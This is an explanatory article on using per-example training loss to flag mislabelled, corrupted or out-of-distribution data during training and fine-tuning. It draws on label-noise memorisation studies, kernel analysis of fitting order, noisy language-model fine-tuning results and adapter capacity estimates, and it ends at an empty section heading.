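# Training loss as an alarm for corrupted or out-of-distribution data

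## What the loss alarm is and what it assumes

A loss alarm is a rule for screening data while a machine-learning model trains on it. For every example, the training program computes the training loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the answer supplied with the example. Training reduces this loss on most examples. If the loss stays above a chosen threshold, the alarm flags the example, or the whole task, as suspect. The alarm is meant to catch two kinds of data before they do damage: corrupted examples, whose label or content is wrong or meaningless, and out-of-distribution examples, which are unlike the data in the model's earlier training. The alarm adds little computation, because the program computes the loss anyway. It is harder to say whether a high loss is a good reason to reject data, because that depends on assumptions about what models fit easily and what they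 do not.

### Loss, gradient descent and adaptation

Consider a model that sorts photographs into classes. For each photograph it produces one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through a case in which the scores 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 for cat, chicken and dog become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The usual loss for such a model is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the supplied label:

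loss = −ln p(supplied label)

The loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37 nats, if the label is "chicken", and −ln 0.10, or 2.30 nats, if the label is "dog". The photograph and the model's output are the same in both cases.

A model that spreads its probability evenly over K classes has a loss of ln K whatever the label. For ten classes, this chance-level loss is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. An untrained classifier of handwritten digits starts at about this loss because it does not yet favour any digit, as students learn in Calvin University's course notebook *MNIST with PyTorch*.

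The loss on an example can exceed the chance level, which is 2.30 nats for ten classes. If a model gives the supplied label a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6 nats, twice the chance level, and at 0.001 it is 6.9. The most probable of ten classes must have a probability of at least one tenth, so the loss is at most 2.30 nats when the label matches the model's top class. A higher loss therefore means that the model rates some other class above the label and is not merely uncertain.

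Training reduces the loss by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers (often many millions of them) that determine its output. The standard method is gradient descent. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The program subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. The size of the multiple is called the learning rate. For a toy problem with two parameters, Dive into Deep Learning's *Landscapes and Gradient Descent* gives 228 steps to cover 99 per cent of the distance to the minimum at a learning rate of 0.1, 47 steps at 0.476, and no convergence at 0.5. The loss after a fixed amount of training therefore depends on settings such as the learning rate as well as on the data.

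The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the class scores is the predicted probabilities minus the label, with the label written as 1 for the supplied class and 0 for the rest. If the model gives the supplied label a probability of 0.01, the gradient on that label's score is −0.99, almost as large in magnitude as it can be. A mislabelled photograph therefore has a stronger effect on the model's updates than nearly any other photograph. If its loss still stays high, something must keep undoing the change, most likely the updates from the many photographs with correct labels.

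Adaptation is further training of an already trained model. Dive into Deep Learning's *Fine-Tuning* describes the most common form in four steps: training a network on a large source dataset, copying it without its output layer, adding a new output layer with random parameters and one output for each new class, and training the result on the new data. In the textbook's example, a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than ten million photographs, learns to recognise hot dogs from 2,000 pictures. Other forms train a small add-on and leave the original parameters unchanged (an adapter), use only a handful of examples (few-shot learning), or update the model on the same inputs it has to handle (test-time training). When the output layer starts out random, the first losses do little to distinguish sound examples from unsound ones, because both tend to have losses near chance level.

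### A running example

Suppose that someone fine-tunes a pretrained network on 10,000 photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and that 200 of them (2 per cent) have a wrong label, such as "truck" for a cat. To use invented figures, after one or two epochs (passes through the data) the network might give each correct label a probability of 0.9 and each wrong one 0.01. A correctly labelled photograph then has a loss of 0.11 nats and a mislabelled one 4.6. The average over all 10,000 is about 0.20, which looks normal, although the 200 mislabelled photographs account for nearly half of the total loss. Someone who monitors only the average will miss them, while a threshold of 2.30 nats on the individual losses would catch all 200 and no correctly labelled photographs.

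If training continues until the network gives the wrong labels a probability of 0.9 as well, their loss falls to 0.11 nats, the same as for every other photograph, and no threshold can separate them. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, give this reason for abandoning methods based on a finished model's outputs, and use the gradients of single examples instead. A loss alarm must therefore specify when in training to measure the loss, as well as what threshold to use.

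Real losses are less tidy. Zhang, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images*, ran much the same experiment on photographs of the retina. They took 10,788 images whose labels senior eye doctors had checked several times, half of them showing moderate or worse diabetic eye disease, and switched the labels of 648. They then took a network pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned it for eight epochs and recorded each image's loss at every epoch. Instead of using a single threshold, they summarised each image's eight losses with six features, such as the mean, the early level and the largest drop, and used a clustering algorithm to split the images into two groups. The suspect group contained 488 of the 648 mislabelled images, or 75 per cent. The other half of the group was 492 correctly labelled images, under 5 per cent of all those with correct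 labels.

The misses included diseased eyes that looked healthy because the lesions were small or the picture was poor, and healthy eyes that looked diseased because of water spots or reflections in the picture. In these cases the wrong label matched how the eye looked. Zhang and colleagues trace real labelling errors to small lesions and unclear boundaries between categories, but they measured the 75 per cent on labels altered on purpose, so the figure may well overstate the method's performance on real errors.

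### What may lie behind a high loss

An alarm may pick up other things besides wrong labels. The input may be garbled, as when a damaged file turns half of a cat photograph into static but the label "cat" is still right. The input may be unfamiliar, like an infrared picture of a cat for a network whose earlier training contained only daylight photographs. The whole task may be unfamiliar, as when the photographs are ordinary but the labels record which of ten photographers took them. Or the example may be correct but slow to fit because it is hard, like a photograph of a black cat asleep on a black sofa.

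Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) formalise much of this in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*. Write P(x) for the probability of an input x, and P(y|x) for the probability of a label y given that input. Mislabelling changes P(y|x) but not P(x). An out-of-distribution example has an input outside the range of the original P(x), while the relation between input and label stays the same. Noisy or pixelated images are near cases, and pictures of dogs in a collection of handwritten digits are far ones. An atypical example is rare but valid, so its P(x) is very small but not zero. Seedat and colleagues treat outliers as candidates for removal, but say that atypical examples should not necessarily be removed and that a practitioner may even need to collect more of them.

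Garbled inputs fit this scheme only while some of the picture survives. Once noise has destroyed it, the input carries no information about the label, and no predictor can do better on fresh data than predicting the class frequencies. With ten equally common classes, that gives an average loss of 2.30 nats. A source's noise floor is the lowest average loss that any predictor can reach on fresh data from it. Even ordinary pictures can have a noise floor well above zero. The softmax chapter of Dive into Deep Learning mentions a blurry photograph that is 60 per cent likely to show a shirt and 40 per cent a T-shirt. Even a model that assigns exactly those probabilities has an expected loss of 0.67 nats on it.

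Zhu and Zhang (2025), in *TrustLoRA*, distinguish two kinds of unfamiliar input: covariate shift, where the input's appearance changes, and semantic shift, where the object belongs to none of the model's classes. They want a reliable model to reject every input from an unknown class and any covariate-shifted input it misclassifies, but to accept covariate-shifted inputs it still classifies correctly, even though they are unfamiliar.

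The scheme of Seedat and colleagues has no category for an unfamiliar task, and formally it would count one as mislabelling. For example, if we relabel every photograph by photographer, P(x) stays the same while P(y|x) changes, just as in mislabelling. But the new labels follow a rule that holds across many photographs, and no single photograph can reveal that rule. An alarm that judges examples one at a time therefore cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct label for a different task.

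### The inference and its premises

Someone who rejects data because its loss stays high is reasoning roughly as follows, where "foreign" covers both unfamiliar inputs and unfamiliar tasks, and data "resists fitting" when its loss stays high under continued training:

1. Corrupted data resists fitting long enough for someone to notice.
2. What resists fitting is corrupted or foreign.
3. Foreign data resists fitting.
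4. Nobody has arranged for bad data to fit well.
5. Therefore, a high loss justifies rejection.

Strictly, only premise 2 supports inferring bad data from a high loss. Hard examples, high noise floors and badly chosen learning rates all count against it. The other three premises concern bad data that the alarm misses. The model may fit corrupted data quickly or out-of-distribution data from the start, and an attacker may design poisoned data (training data altered to change what the model learns) to have a low loss. In probabilistic terms, these three premises also affect the inference, because a high loss is evidence of bad data only if bad examples have a high loss more often than sound ones do. If the two rates were equal, the alarm would do no better than picking examples at random.

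Premise 1 has direct support. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* that the entropy of a model's predictions, a measure of how widely the probabilities spread, falls steadily during training for correctly labelled images and stays relatively high for mislabelled ones. They base their method on this difference and tested it on four medical imaging datasets. The signal can still disappear once a model has fitted its wrong labels, since a difference that persists through one training run can vanish in a longer one. The premise therefore holds only for a stretch of training, and the user has to know roughly when that stretch ends.

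Premise 3 resembles an assumption used in detecting abnormal images. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes detectors that train a network to reproduce normal images and treat a poor reproduction as the sign of an abnormal one. According to the survey, the assumptions behind these detectors do not always hold. The error can also be high even for a normal image if it is shifted by a single pixel, including when the network reproduces normal images perfectly. These detectors measure the error of a fixed network, so the result does not carry over directly to adaptation, where the network can still learn the new material. If anything, the network's ability to learn that material makes premise 3 harder to defend.

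The argument also needs a premise missing from the list, that corrupted or foreign data should be removed. Few would object to removing corrupted data, but the case for removing foreign data is much less clear, because people often adapt a model to teach it something its earlier training did not cover. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, hypothesise that fine-tuning a language model on instructions and responses works best when the data match the model's pretrained distribution, and they warn that training on out-of-distribution responses at scale can hurt performance and robustness. This gives some support for caution about foreign data, but their concern is where the responses come from, which is a narrower question than whether to include an unfamiliar task at all.

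### Detectors that use confidence instead

A loss alarm differs from a more familiar kind of detector, which works on an already trained model and needs neither labels nor further training. The standard baseline for that kind comes from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). It scores each input by the model's confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to the most probable class, and marks inputs with low scores as suspect.

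The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen normal example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen abnormal one; 50 per cent is chance and 100 per cent is perfect. With a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, AUROC was 93 per cent for separating correctly classified test images from misclassified ones, 95 per cent for separating normal images from photographs of unrelated scenes, and 97 per cent for separating normal images from random noise. Subtler differences were harder to detect. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, AUROC was 80 per cent on tweets but only 61 per cent on weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire.

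Confidence is a relative measure here. A digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91 per cent, and detection still succeeded, at 90 per cent AUROC, because real digits tended to receive more. Loss alarms have the same weakness because the loss is computed from the same probabilities. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method for finding wrong labels, which is to train a base model and then use it to give each label a trust score. The paper reports that detection becomes more accurate and more robust when the model is calibrated, which brings its probabilities closer to how often it is right.

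The loss alarm and a confidence detector can disagree because the loss depends on the label and confidence does not. No label can have a higher probability than the top class, so the loss on an example is never less than −ln of the model's confidence. Low confidence therefore guarantees a fairly high loss, but when confidence is high, the loss can be low or high depending on the label. Suppose the fine-tuned network gives a clear photograph of a cat a probability of 0.95 for "cat" and 0.01 for "truck". A confidence detector would pass the photograph under any label, but with the label "truck" the loss is 4.6 nats. Both methods fail if the network classifies a patch of noise as a truck with 91 per cent confidence and its label is also "truck", because the loss is then only 0.09 nats.

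Besides using the label, the loss alarm records how the loss changes during training, which the loss of a fixed model cannot show. Before fine-tuning, an infrared picture of a cat and a picture of a cat labelled "truck" may both have a loss of several nats. A few hundred steps on similar pictures might bring the first loss down to 0.2 and leave the second at 4. The user could not have learned this difference from the original model alone.

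## Why correct examples are usually fitted first

A cat labelled "truck" can keep a high loss for hundreds of training steps while the loss on the other photographs falls close to zero. Most networks can fit such a label, but they take longer to do so. A loss alarm therefore works only if the delay is long enough for someone to notice the high loss. A measurement taken late in training may miss the error because the network has already fitted the wrong label.

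### Fitting labels that follow no rule

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image networks on photographs whose labels they had replaced with random ones. They trained four networks on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. Two were small versions of the convolutional networks Inception and AlexNet, and two were plain networks, one with a single hidden layer of 512 units and the other with three. The table gives the accuracy of each network, in per cent, when trained without any of the usual measures against overfitting.

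| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small) | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 9.8 | 85.8 |
| AlexNet (small) | 1,387,786 | 99.8 | 9.9 | 76.1 |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 10.5 | 52.4 |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.3 | 10.6 | 50.5 |

All four networks fitted nearly every random label, while their test accuracy stayed at the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Their training loss fell to about zero, far below the noise floor of 2.30 nats. That floor limits only the loss on fresh data, so a network can go below it on its training data by memorisation, which means storing examples instead of learning a rule that also applies to other examples.

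Networks of this size have more than enough parameters to do that. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any numerical labels for n examples of d numbers each. For 50,000 photographs of 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this comes to 102,352 parameters, about a sixteenth of what the small Inception network has. The proof shows only that suitable parameter values exist, but gradient descent found some in the experiments. With 1.28 million ImageNet photographs and random labels from 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network still reached 95.2 per cent training accuracy, although nobody had retuned its settings.

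The one clear failure was AlexNet, which did not converge on random labels when trained with weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters towards zero. The small Inception network and the three-layer network still fitted all the random labels under weight decay, and the ImageNet network reached 91.2 per cent with both weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training. The loss can therefore stay high permanently, but in these experiments it usually did not. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) takes the experiment to imply that the class of functions such networks can learn in practice is not simple, even though the networks generalise well on natural data.

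Zhang and colleagues stress that training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor, and that the loss fell quickly once it began to fall. They also found that convergence slowed as the share of random labels rose. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) starts from the same experiments but describes convergence on random labels as much slower. A constant-factor delay hardly matters to whether networks can memorise, but it is the only signal a loss alarm has.

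When Zhang and colleagues replaced the photographs with random pixels, the networks fitted those too, and the loss began to fall sooner than with real photographs and random labels. They suggest that images of noise differ more from one another than photographs of cats do, which makes it easier to give each its own label. Every input in these runs was noise, so the result doesn't show how fast a network fits a few corrupted photographs in an otherwise clean dataset. But it is a reason not to assume that the loss stays high for longer on more heavily corrupted examples.

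### Shared patterns come before single cases

If a network stored examples one by one, they should all be about equally easy to fit. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, tested this by training a two-layer network for one epoch from 100 random starts and counting how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got many examples right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run. With random inputs, the counts looked as if every example had the same chance of being misclassified. Results for real inputs with random labels fell in between, which suggests that the network still made some use of what the images had in common. The real examples it kept getting wrong also show that correct data can be slow to fit.

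Mixtures of sound and unsound data are closer to the data a loss alarm has to monitor. Arpit and colleagues replaced 20 to 80 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits) with random ones and tracked accuracy on held-out images during training. This accuracy peaked before training accuracy became high, then declined as the network went on to fit the random labels. The network had therefore learned most of what carried over to new images when it had yet to fit many of the random labels.

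The same experiments suggest what lengthens the delay. Enlarging the dataset increased the time needed to reach 100 per cent training accuracy far more when some inputs were noise than when all were real, because the model has to memorize each noise input separately, while a new real example mostly repeats patterns it has already learned. Dropout slowed the fitting of random labels more than the other measures Arpit and colleagues tried, with little loss of accuracy on real data. An alarm should therefore have more time to work in a large dataset with strong dropout than in a small dataset without it.

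### Deriving the delay

The order of fitting follows from a simplified model of training, in which the parameters move so little that the network's outputs change almost linearly with them. Let the label y_i be +1 if photograph i shows an animal and −1 if it shows a vehicle, let u_i be the network's output for it, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors y_i − u_i. A gradient step with learning rate η then changes the output for photograph i by

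η × Σ_j H_ij (y_j − u_j)

H_ij measures how much a parameter change that raises the output for photograph j also raises it for photograph i. The kernel is the table of H_ij values for all pairs of photographs. For the networks that Arora and colleagues study, with photographs scaled to unit length, H_ij depends only on the cosine similarity c of the two photographs and equals c(π − arccos c)/2π. It is 0.5 for a photograph paired with itself, 0.46 for two photographs with similarity 0.98, and 0 for two with similarity 0.

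Write e for the list of all errors. Each step multiplies it by the same matrix, so that e(t+1) = (I − ηH) e(t). An eigenvector of H is a pattern of errors across the whole training set, with one number per photograph, that a step shrinks without changing its shape. Its eigenvalue λ determines how much it shrinks. Any list of errors is a sum of such patterns, and each pattern shrinks independently of the rest. After t steps, the error along eigenvector i is

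(1 − ηλ_i)^t × its starting value

If ηλ is 0.1, the error after 50 steps is 0.9^50, or 0.5 per cent, of its initial value. If ηλ is 0.001, 95 per cent of the error remains after 50 steps and 0.7 per cent after 5,000. The network can still fit the second pattern, but it takes a hundred times as long.

Correct labels lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues because similar images usually have the same label, so the updates from one help to fit the others. In an invented group of 100 cat photographs, every pair has similarity 0.98, and 99 photographs are labelled +1 while one is mislabelled −1. The pattern in which all 100 errors are equal has an eigenvalue of 0.5 + 99 × 0.46, or about 46. Every pattern whose errors add up to zero has an eigenvalue of 0.5 − 0.46, or 0.04. The network therefore fits the shared part of the labels over a thousand times faster than the rest, and its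 output for every photograph soon approaches the average label, 0.98. The 99 correct photographs then have an error of 0.02. The mislabelled one has an error of 1.98, almost twice its initial error of 1, and only the slow patterns can reduce it.

The loss on a wrong label can therefore rise before it falls, and in this example the correctly labeled photographs cause all of the rise. The network fits a wrong label more slowly because it disagrees with the labels of similar examples. If an annotator mistook the animal and gave all 100 photographs the label −1, the labels would lie entirely along the fast eigenvector, and the network would fit them as quickly as correct ones.

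Random labels are spread evenly across the eigenvectors on average. If each label is an independent coin toss, the top 1 per cent of eigenvectors account for about 1 per cent of the labels' squared length. Arora and colleagues checked this on 10,000 images from two classes of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, using a network with 10,000 hidden units. The eigenvalues fell off fast. True labels lay largely along the top eigenvectors, random labels were spread almost evenly, and the network fitted the true labels faster. They also constructed labels from the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, and the network fitted these very slowly. Those labels are not random, which suggests that the speed of fitting depends on how well labels match the kernel, whether or not they are correct.

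The derivation is exact only for the simplified model. For a real network, Arora and colleagues prove that the formula holds with high probability, up to a small error, if the network has two layers, starts from small random parameters, trains only its first layer on squared loss and is wide enough. The required width grows with the seventh power of the number of examples. Ignoring constants, 10,000 images would require at least on the order of 10^28 units. Their experiment used 10,000 units, so the theorem does not cover the agreement they observed, which is separate evidence for the formula. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) gives the same account under similar conditions. The network must have far more parameters than it needs, and the learning rate times the number of steps must not be too large.

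### A window that closes

Suppose that correct labels lie along an eigenvector with ηλ = 0.1 and wrong ones along an eigenvector with ηλ = 0.001, and that the alarm flags whatever still has more than half its starting error. The correct part drops below this threshold at step 7, and the wrong part at step 693. The alarm separates the two perfectly from step 7 through step 692, then flags nothing. Real data has many eigenvalues, so the separation appears and fades gradually, and some correct examples are still above the threshold when the first wrong ones fall below it.

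Halving the learning rate η means the model takes about twice as many steps to learn each pattern. The window in which it has fitted the correct examples but not the corrupted ones therefore opens and closes about twice as late. Methods that score examples by their loss use this window, and many record the loss over several epochs so that they don't have to measure it at exactly the right time.

In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-34, a convolutional network with 34 layers, on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40 per cent of the labels at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images. Later it predicted the wrong labels instead.

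They also prove that both stages occur in a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy. The proof assumes two classes whose examples form round clouds of points with opposite centres and a sufficiently small spread. Coin tosses replace a fixed fraction of the labels, chosen at random, so about half of the replacements are wrong. If that fraction is 0.4, for example, about 20 per cent of all labels are wrong, and the number of dimensions must be between 80 and 100 per cent of the number of examples. The result holds as both numbers grow without limit. The classifier first becomes more accurate about the true classes of the mislabelled examples, for a number of steps at least proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate. It eventually memorises every wrong label.

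They explain this by the gap between prediction and label, which scales each example's gradient. At the start of training this gap is about the same for every example, so the correctly labelled majority determines the direction of the weight updates. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) adds that the gradients of mislabelled examples conflict and partly cancel, while those of correctly labelled examples in the same class agree. As the classifier learns the correct labels, the gradients of correctly labelled examples shrink and those of mislabelled examples grow.

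In the running example of 10,000 photographs, when the network gives each of the 9,800 correct labels a probability of 0.9 and each of the 200 wrong labels a probability of 0.01, the gradients on the correct labels' scores have a total size of 980, against 198 for the wrong labels. When the correct labels reach 0.99, their total falls to 98, and the wrong labels now have the larger share. Fitting the correct labels therefore allows the network to start fitting the wrong ones.

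*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves that gradient descent on a neural network fits essentially only the correct labels in the first few iterations, while the parameters are still near their starting values. To begin fitting the wrong labels, the parameters must move much farther away, which takes many more iterations. The proof assumes a particular model of the dataset, a network with far more parameters than examples, and wrong labels on at most a constant fraction of the data. The result supports stopping early, but it does not specify the step at which to stop training a practical network.

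### Does the order hold for pretrained language models?

The experiments and theorems so far concern networks trained from scratch, mostly on images. When a pretrained model is adapted to a new task, the kernel depends on what the model has already learned. If pretraining has made positive reviews similar to one another inside a language model, correct sentiment labels should lie along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues from the first step, and a wrong label should stand out sooner. This is an inference from the linear account, and few experiments have tested it directly.

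*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends part of this account to the fine-tuning of language models, where each word of the output depends on the words before it. Ren splits the influence of one training example on another into their similarity, the gap between prediction and target, and a normalising factor. The first two correspond to the kernel and the error in the derivation above. In image classification, the model's predictions on hard examples zig-zag towards the supplied label, much as the output for the mislabelled cat first moved away from its label.

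The broadest recent experiment measures the outcome of noisy fine-tuning but not the order in which models fit the examples. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) covers three models, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, Qwen2 with 0.5 billion and Llama-2 with 7 billion, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation from English to French. The researchers corrupted 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the training examples and tested each model on 1,000 clean ones. For sentiment they trained on 10,000 reviews for three epochs, with these accuracies in per cent:

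| Model | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

With a fifth of the labels flipped, the models lost between 0.6 and 3.7 points. We would expect this if they had learned the correct labels first and barely begun on the wrong ones, but also if they had memorised the flipped reviews without changing how they judged others. Only the losses on individual training examples could distinguish these explanations. The large drops with 40 per cent of labels flipped show that wrong labels can strongly influence a pretrained model within three epochs.

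Typing and grammatical errors in the input did little harm. GPT-2 still reached 90.9 per cent on sentiment when 40 per cent of the reviews contained typing errors in about a tenth of their words. An alarm could correctly flag such reviews as corrupted, but removing them would barely improve the model's performance.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* summarises an earlier experiment that gives more direct evidence on the order. Tänzer and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT, an older pretrained language model, to find names in text, using data in which some labels were wrong. They distinguished three phases, which they called fitting, settling and memorisation. A separate memorisation phase at the end is expected from the experiments on images, and a settling phase before it would give an alarm time to flag the wrong labels before the model memorises them.

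Which labels are wrong also matters for language models. For GPT-2 with 40 per cent of the sentiment labels flipped, accuracy was 82.3 per cent when the researchers chose the reviews to mislabel at random and 75.5 per cent when they chose them for their influence on the model. They also cite a finding by Zhu and colleagues (2022) that BERT withstands artificial label noise but performs much worse under realistic noise, which depends on the content of the example. In both results, as with the group of 100 cats, errors that follow a pattern have more effect than scattered ones. The linear account predicts that a model also fits patterned errors sooner. Most of the experiments above used randomly flipped labels, so they probably overstate the delay in fitting real mistakes.

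Fine-tuning is often short, and a small adapter may have too little capacity to store many wrong labels, so a run may end before the model fits them. But users cannot rely on this. The researchers repeated the Llama-2 sentiment run with 40 per cent of the labels flipped and changed only the random seed, which determines the order of the examples, among other things. Accuracy on clean reviews was 95.7 per cent with one seed, 83.5 with another and 27.2 with a third. A stopping point that worked in one run may therefore come too late in another with the same settings.

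## What a plateau or a diverging loss can mean

Most networks can fit even wrong labels if they train long enough, so wrong labels alone usually don't explain a loss that stays high permanently. The data may contain randomness that no model can predict, and the trainable part of the model may be too small to memorise it. Or the optimisation may be failing, which would keep the loss high on sound data too. A loss that rises and doesn't recover usually indicates an optimisation problem, although some kinds of noise can trigger one.

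### The noise floor of random text

Language models make the noise floor easy to calculate. Such a model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss is the cross-entropy, with the token that does come next as the label. Suppose that chance picks this token from k equally likely ones, to which the model gives the probabilities q_1 to q_k. The expected loss is

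−(1/k) × (ln q_1 + ln q_2 + … + ln q_k)

This is smallest when every q equals 1/k. If two of the probabilities differ, moving a little probability from the larger to the smaller lowers the loss on the less probable token by more than it raises the loss on the more probable one. The noise floor is therefore ln k, and each tenfold increase in k adds 2.3 nats.

| Equally likely tokens | Noise floor (nats per token) |
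|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 3.9 |
| 500 | 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 8.5 |
| 50,000 | 10.8 |
| 200,000 | 12.2 |

Meaningful text can have as high a loss as gibberish drawn from a small vocabulary. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) reports held-out losses of 3.28 and 2.87 nats per token for two small language models trained on Wikipedia articles. Random strings of hexadecimal digits have a floor of ln 16, or 2.8 nats, if each digit is a token, which is about the same as the better model's loss on Wikipedia. A threshold of 5 nats would flag gibberish only if it was drawn from a large vocabulary.

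Repeated text has an even lower loss floor. Eight random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 have a total loss of about 87 nats the first time they appear. If the same eight tokens then repeat to fill a sequence of 1,024, a model that detects the repetition can predict all the rest, and the average loss is 0.08 nats per token.

A pretrained model usually starts well above the floor because it was trained to predict real text. Tan and colleagues tested several models on 64-token sequences, with each token drawn at random from a set of 2,048. The floor for these sequences is 7.6 nats per token, but Qwen2.5-0.5B started at about 11.6 and Pythia-70M at 21.2. Training can remove this excess if the model learns only that any of the 2,048 tokens may come next. The loss on gibberish can therefore fall by many nats before it levels off, so a steep early drop doesn't show that the data is meaningful.

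Noise scattered through a document also raises the loss on the real tokens around it. Suppose each token has a 55 per cent chance of being noise, and the noise consists of five equally likely tokens that never occur in the real text. The best possible model assigns noise a probability of 55 per cent at every position. A noise token then has a loss of ln 5 − ln 0.55, or 2.2 nats, and the loss on every real token is 0.8 nats higher than it would be in clean text. In such a document, a real word that is moderately hard to predict can easily have a higher loss than the noise.

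### How small an adapter must be to fail

A model has to memorise its training data to get below the noise floor on that data, and memorising takes storage capacity. A random label from ten classes carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so memorising random labels for 10,000 examples takes about 33,000 bits.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much information a parameter can hold. They trained language models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters from scratch on sequences of random tokens, for a million steps. Random tokens follow no rule, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them, and the improvement in its loss over chance measures how many bits it has stored. The number of bits stored grew with dataset size, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, about 9,200 parameters could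 hold the 33,000 bits.

That figure comes from whole models. Tan and colleagues applied the same method to LoRA adapters, which add a pair of small trainable matrices to each weight matrix they modify. On a base model with 2.2 million parameters, the adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter after 256,000 steps. Prompt tuning, which trains only a set of vectors placed before the input, stored 0.19 bits per parameter in a single run. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives a lower figure, about 0.8 bits per parameter, for small transformers (the standard architecture of language models) trained on random labels. It measures what the model holds at the end of training rather than at the best point during training.

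| Estimate | Trainable part | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed for 33,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Whole model | 3.6 | 9,200 |
| Tan and colleagues | LoRA adapter | 2.0 to 3.4 | 9,800 to 16,600 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Whole model | 0.8 | about 41,000 |
| Tan and colleagues | Prompt vectors | 0.19 | about 175,000 |

Ordinary LoRA adapters are much larger than this. The smallest that Tan and colleagues fitted to all the linear layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B had 550,000 parameters and stored about 1.2 million bits, 37 times as many as the random labels required. They estimate that a typical adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 80 million bits.

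Capacity can run out if someone trains only a new output layer. With 512 input features and ten classes, that layer has 5,130 parameters. Morris and colleagues cite older research that found a limit of 2 bits per parameter for single-layer networks, which gives about 10,000 bits in this case. If a model stores C bits about the random labels of n examples in K classes, its average training loss is roughly

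ln K − (C × ln 2)/n

For the output layer, the loss would level off at about 2.30 − 0.71 = 1.59 nats, well below chance level but far from zero. This estimate is rough because most of these capacity figures come from language models trained on random tokens and may not apply exactly to labelled photographs.

A few wrong labels take much less space to store than a full set of random ones. In the running example, a network that already predicts the right class for every photograph only has to store which 200 of the 10,000 are exceptions and which of the nine wrong classes each is labeled with. The first takes about 1,400 bits and the second another 630, which about a thousand parameters could hold at 2 bits each. Lack of capacity will therefore rarely keep the loss on scattered wrong labels high.

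Lack of repetition is a more likely cause. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which transformers stored 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. Fine-tuning often makes only a few passes through the data. Tan and colleagues planted 36 random eight-digit numbers, of 26.4 bits each, as answers in a fine-tuning dataset and trained a 2.2-million-parameter adapter for three passes. On average, it stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once in the dataset, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. The adapter had ample room, since all 36 numbers together carry less than 1,000 bits. After three passes, a number that appeared once still had a loss of about 15 nats, although it was the correct answer.

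The effect on the loss also depends on the amount of noise. Tan and colleagues trained the 550,000-parameter adapter on increasingly large sets of random sequences, for 16,000 steps each. It stored 98 per cent of the information in 800 sequences, 93 per cent in 1,600 and 54 per cent in 3,200. With 6,400 sequences it stored nothing measurable, and the loss never fell below the noise floor. The adapter also made fewer passes over each sequence in the larger sets, so capacity was not the only limit. An alarm based on the loss at the end of training would have detected the set of 6,400 random sequences but missed the set of 800.

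### Plateaus that come from the settings

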